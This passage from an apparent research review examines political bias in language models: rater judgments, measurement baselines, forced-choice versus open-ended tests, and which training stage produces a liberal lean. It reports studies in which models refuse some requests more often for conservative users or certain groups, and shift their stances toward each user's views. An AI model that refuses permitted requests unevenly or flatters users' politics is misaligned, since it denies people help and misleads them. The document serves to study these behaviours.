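- Liberals and conservatives disagree about what is offensive.
- Raters mark down some conservative positions as offensive even when the wording is polite.
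- The reward model learns to penalize those positions as well as rude wording.

People disagree about which language is offensive, but conservatives are not always more tolerant of it. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts. More conservative participants found anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.37, but found posts in African American English more offensive. People with conservative and traditionalist attitudes also objected more to swearing, so a penalty for swearing matches conservative taste more than liberal taste.

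One post that the researchers classed as anti-Black reads "Where is white history month?" It contains no slur or insult, and people with different politics could well disagree about whether it is a racist remark or a legitimate complaint. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Political leaning no longer significantly predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts, but scores on a scale of racist beliefs still did.

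Automatic tools for detecting offensive language do not clearly enforce liberal norms either. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) compared several such tools with Republican, Democratic and independent raters. All three groups agreed with the tools to a similar extent about what was offensive, and Republicans agreed with them slightly more than the other groups did about what was not.

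A related penalty on wording in reward models falls on Black speakers rather than conservatives. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) reports that reward models predicted human preferences 4 percent less accurately on average for African American Language than for mainstream English, and often gave it lower scores.

The choice of raters still matters. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) used 16,221 Americans' judgements of 102,463 online comments to simulate which comments moderators of different genders, races and sexual orientations would remove. Gaps in representation left some groups less protected than others from comments they considered toxic. The study did not compare political parties.

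In theory, a few raters who take offence at a position would be enough to tilt a model against it. If one rater in ten always marks a polite conservative answer as more harmful than a polite liberal one, and the rest choose at random, the liberal answer wins 55 percent of the comparisons. Tuning can turn this small advantage into a large one.

### Tests of unequal treatment

In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models for jokes told by a member of one group about another, then swapped the groups, using the same 80 request templates both times. The table shows each model's refusal rate in the listed direction minus its rate in the reverse direction, in percentage points.

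| Joke | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about a poor one | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Straight person about a gay one | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Man about a woman | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| White person about a Black one | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |

These pairs had the largest gaps in their categories, so they overstate the typical difference, but in every pair models were more willing to mock the group that traditionally has more power. Someone who thinks that mocking weaker groups does more harm could call this fair, while someone who thinks the same rule should apply to every group could call it bias. That disagreement is itself political, so the result supports the idea that norms of politeness are partly political. It is weaker evidence of a penalty on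 conservative positions, because a model can refuse to mock poor people and still argue against raising the minimum wage.

Kim and colleagues included Grok as a model with less censorship in its training. Its smaller gaps suggest that safety training contributes to the pattern, but Grok differs from the others in many ways, and the study has no before-and-after comparison.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing viewpoints in *Framing the Narrative*. They gave the models a short biography describing the user as liberal, neutral or conservative, then asked questions from national election surveys. Three models refused conservative users more often than liberal ones.

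| Model | Refusals, liberal user | Refusals, neutral user | Refusals, conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |

GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had no gap of five points or more. But Gemini often discussed the issue without giving the requested rating, and it did so more often for conservative users.

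Rude wording cannot explain these gaps, because the questions were identical. The models may have expected conservative users to want answers that raters would call offensive, which would fit the argument, but the reason is unclear from the experiment. Llama 3.1 treated neutral users almost like conservative ones, so it seems to have made an exception for liberals. The direction of the gap also varies across tests. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, another Claude model, Opus 4.8, was far more willing to take a position with strongly conservative users than with anyone else. It is also unclear from these figures whether harmlessness ratings created the gap, since all the models had completed every stage of training.

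### Rating tone and position separately

One reply to the argument is that developers can ask raters about tone and position separately, much as DeepMind did with Sparrow's rules. A rule against insults could apply equally to both sides of the minimum wage debate.

Researchers could check whether it did by scoring a liberal and a conservative answer, each in a polite and a rude version, with a reward model r:

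penalty on position = r(liberal, polite) − r(conservative, polite)

penalty on tone = r(polite) − r(rude), separately for each side

If raters had penalized only tone, they would have scored liberal and conservative answers of equal quality and tone about the same, and rudeness would have lowered scores equally for both sides. If rudeness lowered scores more for conservative answers, that would mean raters tolerated rudeness more from liberals.

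The separation works well for insults and threats, but less well when the wording is itself in dispute. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term moved the answer to the other side of the issue in 16.9 percent of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2 percent for closed ones. Raters told to judge only tone would still have to decide whether "illegal immigrants" is an insult or an ordinary description.

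## How political lean is measured

Researchers mostly measure a lean against one of four baselines.

| Baseline | What counts as a lean | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of a scale | Answers fall on one side of the middle value | The test's author decides where the middle is |
| Public opinion | Answers differ from those of the average or median citizen | It varies by country and year |
| Party positions | Answers are closer to one party than to its rivals | Opposing parties sometimes agree |
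| Expert consensus | Answers depart from established findings | It exists only for factual questions |

The choice can reverse the result. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. One of the proposals they used was that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. Grok 4.3 received 77 writing requests about it and refused three. A classifier scored the other 74 texts from −2 (only arguments against) to +2 (only arguments in favour). Eleven texts scored +2, one +1, 25 scored 0, 17 scored −1 and 20 scored −2, so the average was

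(11 × 2 + 1 − 17 − 20 × 2) / 74 = −0.46

Grok's texts leaned slightly against the proposal when measured from the midpoint, but in favour of it when measured from the position of the Social Democrats, the main party of the Swedish left. This is because the Social Democrats completely disagreed with the proposal, which put them at −2, along with three parties on the right. The other five models averaged +0.83, which puts Grok well to the conservative side of them.

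The midpoint of a political scale may not match public opinion. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* places models and American voters on a scale where the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the average strong Republican is at 1. The median voter is near 0.30, so a model at 0.40 would be left of the midpoint but right of the median voter. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) used the average American as their baseline and reported that ChatGPT's values differed from it.

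On factual questions, measuring lean from the midpoint of a scale can make accurate answers look biased. Timoneda scored answers about climate change from 0 to 10, with 10 for the scientific consensus. Grok 4.3's answers averaged 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing about themselves and 6.8 for strongly sceptical users. The 6.8 average is on the liberal side of the midpoint but well short of the consensus.

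### Forced-choice tests

The main early study is *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024). Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each, for a total of 2,640 tests. Rozado asked each question in a new conversation, placing it between a randomly chosen introduction and a closing phrase that pushed the model to pick one of the allowed answers. GPT-3.5 then matched each reply to an answer. In a sample of 119 replies, its matches were the same as Rozado's 93 percent of the time.

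| Test | Typical result for the 24 chat models |
|---|---|
| Political Compass | Left of centre on economic and social questions |
| Political Spectrum Quiz | Left of centre overall and on "culture war" questions |
| Eysenck Political Test | Nearer to social democrats than to conservatives |
| iSideWith, American edition | More agreement with Democrats and Greens than with Republicans and Libertarians |
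| iSideWith, British edition | More agreement with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than with the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz | Progressive |
| Nolan Test | Centrist |

The four tests missing from the table also put most models left of centre, so the Nolan Test is the only exception. Like the World's Smallest Political Quiz, it scores economic and personal issues separately. On economic issues, the models averaged 33 on the quiz, where 50 is neutral, but showed no significant lean on the Nolan Test. Rozado had no explanation for the difference. At least one of the two midpoints must be a poor guide to the political centre, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

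Rozado points out that a score near the centre can come from moderate answers or from strong answers on both sides that cancel out. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare and immigration and strongly conservative ones on policing. Across all models and issues in that study, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only 3 percent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

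In Rozado's tests, an average of 11 percent of replies were invalid, meaning that they matched none of the allowed answers. The rate was 33 percent for GPT-4 and 31 percent for Claude Instant, mostly because these models replied that they had no political preferences. Rozado repeated each question that drew an invalid reply, up to ten times. If GPT-4's invalid replies had come at random, the chance of ten in a row would have been about 1 in 60,000, so repeating a question would nearly always have produced a valid answer. GPT-4's published scores therefore reflect only the two thirds of its replies that were valid.

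### Whether a forced answer means anything

Paul Röttger and colleagues argued in 2024 that political orientation tests are not a valid way to examine language models, because models answer the same or similar questions differently from one time to the next and because a fixed list of answers is an artificial constraint. They also found that models answered differently when they could reply freely.

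Rozado replied that the results consistently lean the same way. When a model retook a test, its score typically varied by about 8 percent of its average, despite the random introductions and closing phrases. This is a good answer to the charge of randomness but a weaker one to the objection about wording, because the questions themselves stayed the same. It does not address the objection about fixed answers, since a model could consistently pick a side that it would never take unprompted. Rozado accepts that this concern is more valid and recommends studying long, open-ended answers.

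*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* tested rewording more directly. Its voter test originally told each model to pretend to be an American voter and say whether it supported or opposed a policy. The researchers changed the verb, dropped the pretence, or asked the model to answer as a language model. They measured agreement with the original answers by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

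Agreement between answers averaged a kappa of about 0.7 when the prompt used different verbs, and also when it dropped the pretence. If half the answers would match by chance, a kappa of 0.7 means that 85 percent matched. Answers that stable can support an average over dozens of questions but not a claim about any single policy. Several models refused when asked to answer as language models. The averages cover only the 33 of 43 models that took a stance on at least half of the questions in every version.

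The order of the options can matter even more. One base model, Mistral Nemo, chose "support" for every policy when that option came first and "oppose" for every policy when the order was reversed. Most models in the study were much steadier, but a test with one fixed order would have attributed to Mistral Nemo a political position it did not have.

The measured lean also depends on the kind of question. In the same study, models voted as members of Congress on 1,221 bills and mostly landed between the two parties. When they answered 46 survey questions as voters, all of them fell on the Democratic side. The two tests differed in material as well as comparison group. A short description of a bill rarely makes clear which side is liberal, and the models matched the usual Republican vote about as often as the usual Democratic one. Their apparent moderation in Congress may therefore be due in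 large part to not recognising which side was which. Timoneda cites a similar result from Switzerland, where Joel Barmettler found that most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real referendums.

Forced answers can still be informative. A model that picks "agree" when forced to judge a higher minimum wage might, in an ordinary answer, put workers' pay first or explain the supporters' case in more detail. A model's replies can also lean to one side before anyone asks for its position. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the user's side in their replies to the user's remarks, then took no position in about three quarters of their replies to the direct question.

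An experiment in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* tested whether a model's political lean influences people. The researchers used forced-choice scores to pick the most liberal and most conservative models on gun control, immigration, police and taxes, then had 1,523 Americans discuss a proposal with a model for three minutes. Models that weren't instructed to argue for a side had no detectable effect on participants' views. The estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had said in advance would matter. Instructing models to argue for a side added 10.6 points. A forced-choice lean appears to predict persuasion poorly in one short conversation, though many conversations over months could have an effect that this design would miss.

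### Replies to real users

Open-ended tests let the model decide whether to take a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* built one from a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A classifier found 1,019 political conversations, and the researchers put each user's question to five newer models. Three judge models read the original answer and the five new ones side by side, without being told which model wrote each, and labelled each answer liberal, conservative or neutral. The table covers the 883 conversations with valid labels from all three judges. Net lean is the percentage of liberal answers minus the percentage of conservative ones.

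| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | +23.5 |

Most answers from every model were neutral, which a forced-choice test could not have shown. Among the answers that took a side, every model gave more liberal than conservative ones, the same direction of lean as on the survey questions. Nearly all of the newer models gave liberal answers on criminal justice, racial equality, economic inequality and the environment.

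Net lean is an average, so two models can have similar scores even if one takes sides more often. Grok's net lean is almost equal to that of the original GPT answers, but Grok took a side in a third of its answers and the GPT models in a fifth. The judges labelled 59 percent of Grok's replies to requests for alternative histories of Nazi Germany as conservative, and these replies account for roughly a third of all its conservative labels. Few people would choose such stories as a measure of conservatism, and without them Grok's net lean would look more liberal.

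The labels are not very reliable, since agreement between pairs of judges averaged a kappa of only 0.38. The judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which also made three of the models being compared. Because the judges saw all six answers together, a mildly liberal answer may have looked neutral beside a strongly liberal one. Large differences, such as the one between Mistral and the original GPT answers, are more reliable than the order of models a few points apart.

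### Slant as readers see it

People can judge the answers instead. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models as left-leaning.

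An Alibaba model generated an answer in favor of abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that it gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Readers rated it as left-leaning, possibly as much because of these omissions as because of its conclusion.

Readers judged slant against their own idea of neutrality, so partisanship could distort the ratings. Republicans did see more slant than Democrats did. But Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, even though the hostile media effect would lead them to find balanced answers too conservative. That makes the finding harder to dismiss than if only Republicans had reported a slant.

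Readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's. Average ratings for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Readers rated models from xAI, the maker of Grok, the second most left-leaning. In the survey by Stray and colleagues a year later, which measured approval, Grok was the only model whose default answers showed no liberal lean. The two studies tested different versions of Grok and asked participants different questions. A reader can approve of an answer they recognise as left-leaning, or see no slant in an answer and dislike it for being vague.

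Approval also depends on the user's prompt. Stray and colleagues found significantly lower approval for answers to politically charged prompts than for answers to neutral prompts on the same issues. A survey that used only neutral prompts would miss this difference. Hall acknowledges that perception has a more basic limit as a measure, because readers may see a factually wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as biased.

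### Writing requests in the Swedish election

People often ask a chat model to write something without asking for its opinion. For their Swedish study, Bruinsma and colleagues therefore used requests for speeches, opinion pieces, policy briefs and social media posts, adapted from a collection that Röttger and colleagues had built from real user requests. They combined 77 such requests with 107 proposals, 97 of them from online guides that match voters with parties. One version of each combination was neutral, one called the proposal a good idea, and one called it a bad idea. The six models tested produced 148,302 responses in total.

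The models usually argued the side they were told to argue. When the request was neutral, GPT's texts were mostly balanced or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok's texts mostly gave only supporting arguments on 50 proposals, and DeepSeek's did on 38. No model mainly opposed any proposal.

That last result probably says more about the requests than about politics. The researchers' example of a neutral request asks for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites arguments in favour. Two proposals on gender make the effect visible, because they point in opposite political directions. One would introduce a third legal gender, and the other would repeal the Gender Recognition Act. If a model's score combines a tendency to support whatever the request proposes, a, with a lean towards wider gender recognition, l, then

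score on third gender = a + l

score on repeal = a − l

Half the sum of the two scores gives a, and half the difference gives l.

| | Third legal gender | Repeal | Support for any proposal (a) | Lean (l) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | −0.46 | +1.92 | 0.73 | −1.19 |
| Average of the other five | +0.83 | +0.79 | 0.81 | +0.02 |

The calculation is rough because the proposals are not exact opposites, but it suggests that the other models had almost no lean on this subject and supported both proposals because the requests were written in favour of them. Grok was nearly as willing to support a proposal but clearly leaned conservative. It also gave more support than the others to deporting people for minor offences, banning burqas in public and imprisoning children.

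Bruinsma and colleagues compared the models with parties by averaging the distance between a model's score and each party's position over 97 proposals. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52 points, though Grok was almost equally close to the Moderates, the prime minister's party on the right. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports Bruinsma's conclusion that the models tend to be near the centre of Swedish politics.

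The distance measure makes a strong party preference hard to find in balanced text. The parties' positions could be −2, −1, +1 or +2, but never 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, which would put it one or two points from every party. The nearest party would be the one with the mildest answers, whatever its politics. This matters most for GPT, whose distances to the Social Democrats and the Center Party were almost identical. The check of the classifier against human readers is also unfinished, but the differences between Grok and the other models on migration, crime and gender are probably too large for its results to overturn.

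### Why recent tests disagree

In June 2026, the Washington Post tested whether chatbots gave balanced responses on controversial political issues. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered both sides. The Decoder reported the shares of answers that presented only a left-leaning position.

| Model | Only left-leaning |
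|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers. Arya comes from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, so its result suggests that a developer's politics alone do not determine a model's lean. Grok gave an exclusively right-leaning answer on transgender rights, which matches Elon Musk's public position and Grok's Swedish texts on gender.

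GPT is the most puzzling case because it was one-sided in the American test but balanced in the Swedish one. The tests used different model versions and different tasks, with questions about controversies in one and requests for policy briefs in the other. They also differed in scoring. The newspaper's figures group left-leaning answers together across all issues, while the Swedish figures record support for proposals from both left and right, so a high Swedish score on its own does not indicate a political direction.

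A model's measured lean also depends on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues report that a similar test in the United States found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Swedish politics is generally further left on taxes and welfare, so a model that gives much the same advice on these subjects in both countries could be on the left in the United States and near the centre in Sweden. Sweden also has eight parties instead of two, which makes a model more likely to be about equally close to several of them.

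The format of the question may also explain a disagreement within Scandinavia. In early 2026, researchers in Denmark also took statements from guides that match voters with candidates, but asked the models to take positions on them. In its headline, University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) calls chatbots biased and advises against using them for political advice. The Swedish researchers, who asked for texts, found no clear party preference. The two groups tested different models in different party systems, so format is only part of the explanation. Its effect is in the expected direction, though, because asking for a position removes the balanced answers that kept GPT near zero in Sweden.

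These results describe different behaviours, so a developer could honestly cite the Swedish study as evidence of balance while a critic cited the Post. The writing test is more relevant to someone who wants help with a speech, while the Post's test is more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot what to think about a controversy. The readers' ratings collected by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall support the general direction of the Post's results.

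### Answers that change with the user

All the tests so far treat a model as having one lean for everyone. Timoneda measured how far answers follow the user, by fitting a line to each system's scores:

stance = c + b × u

Here u is the user's position, with 0 for an undecided user, c is the stance the system takes when answering an undecided user, and b is how far that stance moves with each step in the user's position. A positive b means the system moves towards the user. If a test includes equal numbers of users on each side, their positions cancel and the average stance is c, whatever b is. A system that told everyone what they wanted to hear could therefore get the same average as one that gave everyone the same moderate answer.

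Timoneda tested whether the systems could follow a user's opinion at all by asking a harmless question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six systems shifted their answers toward the user's view. For Grok, b was 4.3 points per step, so its answers to people who disliked pineapple and people who liked it were almost nine points apart on a ten-point scale. The gap was smallest for Mistral, at about 3.4 points. Systems that follow users less on politics therefore have some kind of restraint specific to that subject, whether a developer added it deliberately or it emerged in training.

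That restraint varied even between two contested subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 took no position on Catalan independence in 96 percent of its replies, regardless of the user's view, but on abortion it had answered strongly conservative users far more often than others. DeepSeek rarely took a position on abortion but usually took one on Catalonia, where it moved towards the user's view. Grok opposed independence with every kind of user. A test on one issue is therefore a poor guide to how a system will treat users on another.

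Some adaptation spreads to subjects the user has not mentioned. After the abortion questions, Timoneda's simulated users asked about gun access. Only Grok's answers followed the politics the users had revealed earlier, although all the systems could place users correctly on a liberal-conservative scale.

How a model adapts to users' politics can also differ between releases while its overall average barely changes. When Grok 3 took a position on abortion in February 2026, its answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2, where 10 means legal in all cases. By July, Grok 4.3's answers to the same kind of user averaged less than 5. Across all users, with refusals counted as 5, the averages were 5.1 for Grok 3 and 4.7 for Grok 4.3.

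Timoneda used scripts to simulate users, and each conversation started with no history. With real users, ChatGPT can draw on its memory of earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a Princeton audit of 160 Americans' own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked ChatGPT about candidates, the administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

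Each question went out four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models rated all four answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which had used memory. The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT's answers vary anyway. The researchers calculated

effect of memory = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting

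The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. Both effects are statistically significant, though the second is less so. The analysis is preliminary.

An average shift of 0.1 points is small if every answer moved by that much, but would be more worrying if one answer in thirty moved by three points. The audit contains at least one three-point shift. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with it, which recommended the Democratic candidate. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and attribute most of the change in slant to what the answers emphasised.

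The comparison may also understate personalization. Even with memory off, a model often has access to a user's full name and approximate location, so the baseline answers may already have depended on who was asking.

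## Which stage of training a liberal lean comes from

Most chat models score left of centre by American standards on tests that force them to choose an answer. People who attribute this lean to human feedback usually blame the raters. It could also come from the pretraining text, the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, the reward model or the optimization that follows, and each of these sources would leave different evidence.

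| Possible source | How it would produce a liberal lean | What researchers should then find |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Liberal opinions outnumber conservative ones in the text | The base model already leans |
| Example answers | The model imitates liberal answers | The lean appears or grows during supervised fine-tuning |
| Raters | Raters choose liberal answers more often | The lean appears during preference training and changes with the raters |
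| Reward model | It scores liberal answers higher than the raters' choices justify | The same comparisons produce different leans in different reward models |
| Optimization | It magnifies a small gap in reward | A mild lean becomes an extreme one |

Several of these may be true at once. Optimization cannot start a lean, for example, because it needs a gap in reward to magnify.

### Survey answers before and after human feedback

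The main evidence that the liberal lean comes from human feedback is a study by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research polls. They then compared the models' answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

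For each question, they recorded how much probability a model gave to each option. A group of people also has a distribution of answers, so the researchers could measure the distance between the two. They used the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the smallest amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. For a question with N options,

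similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and a model's score is the average over all questions. Suppose a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a model always picks the first. Then 30 percent has to move one step, 20 percent two steps and 10 percent three, so W is 1 and the similarity is 0.67. A model that gave every option 25 percent would score 0.83 without having any opinion at all. Because the measure favours spread-out answers, the gaps between groups are more informative than the scores themselves.

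| Group | Similarity to davinci (base model) | Similarity to text-davinci-003 (tuned with reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model resembled every group less than davinci did, but the drop was smallest for liberals and the wealthy. Davinci had been closest to moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's tuned models also resembled well-educated people more.

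Much of the drop in similarity came from text-davinci-003's certainty. The model typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99 percent. Real Democrats are more divided. The model's answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates, but not the range of opinion within those groups. Optimization would produce this pattern if it magnified a mild preference. The lean also had exceptions, such as religion, on which text-davinci-003 and its predecessor, text-davinci-002, were closest to conservatives.

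Results from the other models in the study weaken the evidence for a link between human feedback training and a liberal lean. The next table shows each model's similarity to liberals minus its similarity to conservatives, so a positive number means the model was closer to liberals.

| Model | Type | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|
| j1-grande (AI21) | Base | −0.014 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21) | Tuned | +0.008 |
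| ada (OpenAI) | Base | −0.012 |
| text-ada-001 | Tuned | −0.011 |
| davinci (OpenAI) | Base | +0.001 |
| text-davinci-001 | Tuned | +0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 | Tuned | +0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 | Tuned with reinforcement learning | +0.038 |

Tuning hardly changed the small model ada. AI21's tuned model moved a little, but it was still closest to moderates, as the base models were. Text-davinci-002, which OpenAI tuned without reinforcement learning, already had half the gap of text-davinci-003. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model than davinci, so differences between those two may not come from tuning alone.

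### Whether the raters were liberal

Text-davinci-003 came to resemble people demographically similar to the raters OpenAI hired for InstructGPT. Those raters were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65, an age group that all nine models represented poorly. Santurkar and colleagues point out the similarity but warn against concluding that the models had copied their raters, because OpenAI has not disclosed what data or workers it used for its commercial systems.

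Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, see "a clear selection effect" in OpenAI's choice of raters who agreed with its researchers. Such screening can easily give a group of raters a political lean. If applicants split evenly between left and right, and 60 percent of those on the left passed but only 40 percent of those on the right, the raters would be 60 percent left-wing. In the earlier example with two political camps, a 60 percent majority led the model to pick the left answer 88 percent of the time when it had no balanced option.

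There is no public evidence that liberals passed more often. What OpenAI has published about its raters also fits the theory poorly. No country was home to more of the 19 raters who answered its survey than Bangladesh, which is mostly Muslim, yet the tuned models resembled non-religious Americans more than Muslim Americans. If the raters did give the models a liberal lean, they may have done so by following instructions or by guessing what OpenAI's customers would like. Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the framing of instructions affects the result, and they said the exact cause of the lean was unclear.

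### Reward models that favour left-leaning statements

Researchers can also test a reward model directly, before it is used to train a chat model. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The two statements in each pair were on the same topic and as similar as possible in style and length. They then scored the statements with three public reward models trained on standard preference datasets. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher rewards on average. Larger reward models had a stronger lean, but they also had different training data, so size may not be the reason.

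In a second experiment, the researchers trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, without using human preferences. They used three sizes of the base model Pythia and four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, school science, questions that tend to draw false answers, and obvious facts written by AI. Before training, they removed the few political examples, which made up about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher.

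The lean varied by topic. The figures below, calculated from the study's regression, are the reward for right-leaning statements minus the reward for left-leaning ones, so a negative number indicates a liberal lean. Only the signs and the order of the topics can be compared between the two columns, because their scales differ.

| Topic | Public reward models | Reward models trained only on truthfulness |
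|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Both kinds of reward model favoured the conservative statements on taxes. A simple preference for liberal opinions among raters would not obviously explain this exception.

Style could explain some of the lean. If false statements and conservative ones both contained more words such as "not", a reward model might learn to penalize those words and so score conservative statements lower. Fulay and colleagues checked this with a very simple model that uses only sequences of three words. It reproduced the lean when trained on the AI-written facts but not on the other three datasets. The researchers could not rule out that GPT-3.5, which wrote all the political statements, made the liberal ones more appealing.

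### Bias or accuracy

The truthfulness models had their strongest liberal lean on labour unions, more than three times as strong as on climate change, and they favoured conservative statements on the death penalty. Views on unions and the death penalty depend heavily on values. This pattern suggests that the models don't lean left mainly because they learned to recognise truth and liberal statements are more often true. If that were the main reason, the lean should be strongest where evidence can settle the question. The explanation is still plausible for climate change, where one side of the political argument is closer to the scientific consensus.

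Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, object to the word "bias" for another reason. They reserve it for prejudiced or distorted judgement. The seven chat models they tested ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. This ordering is typically liberal, and the researchers regard it as a legitimate difference of principle. They compare the models to people behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", who choose principles of justice without knowing their own race, class or talents.

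The comparison is strained because a model learns from writers who knew who they were, and Neuman and colleagues themselves call the training data unrepresentative. Their distinction does show that a lean need not involve a mistake, but it doesn't settle whether a company should give one set of principles more weight in a product that people of all parties use.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) takes a stronger position in its title. The title is strictly true only if aims such as honesty and avoiding harm push a model left whatever else its developers do. The reversal on taxes counts against that, as do Grok's conservative texts on gender in the Swedish study. The paper itself cites research in which models leaned left on some topics and right on others.

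Separating facts from values is a more workable approach. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, recommends that developers aim for accuracy on factual questions and neutrality on most lawful questions of value. Researchers could sort the pairs of political statements this way before scoring them. A higher reward for the left-leaning statement would not be a fault if the evidence supported that statement, but it would count as a lean if the two statements differed only in values.

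### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Fulay and colleagues could not say where the lean in their reward models came from. One possible source is Pythia, the language model they trained further to make the reward models, which may have kept associations from its pretraining.

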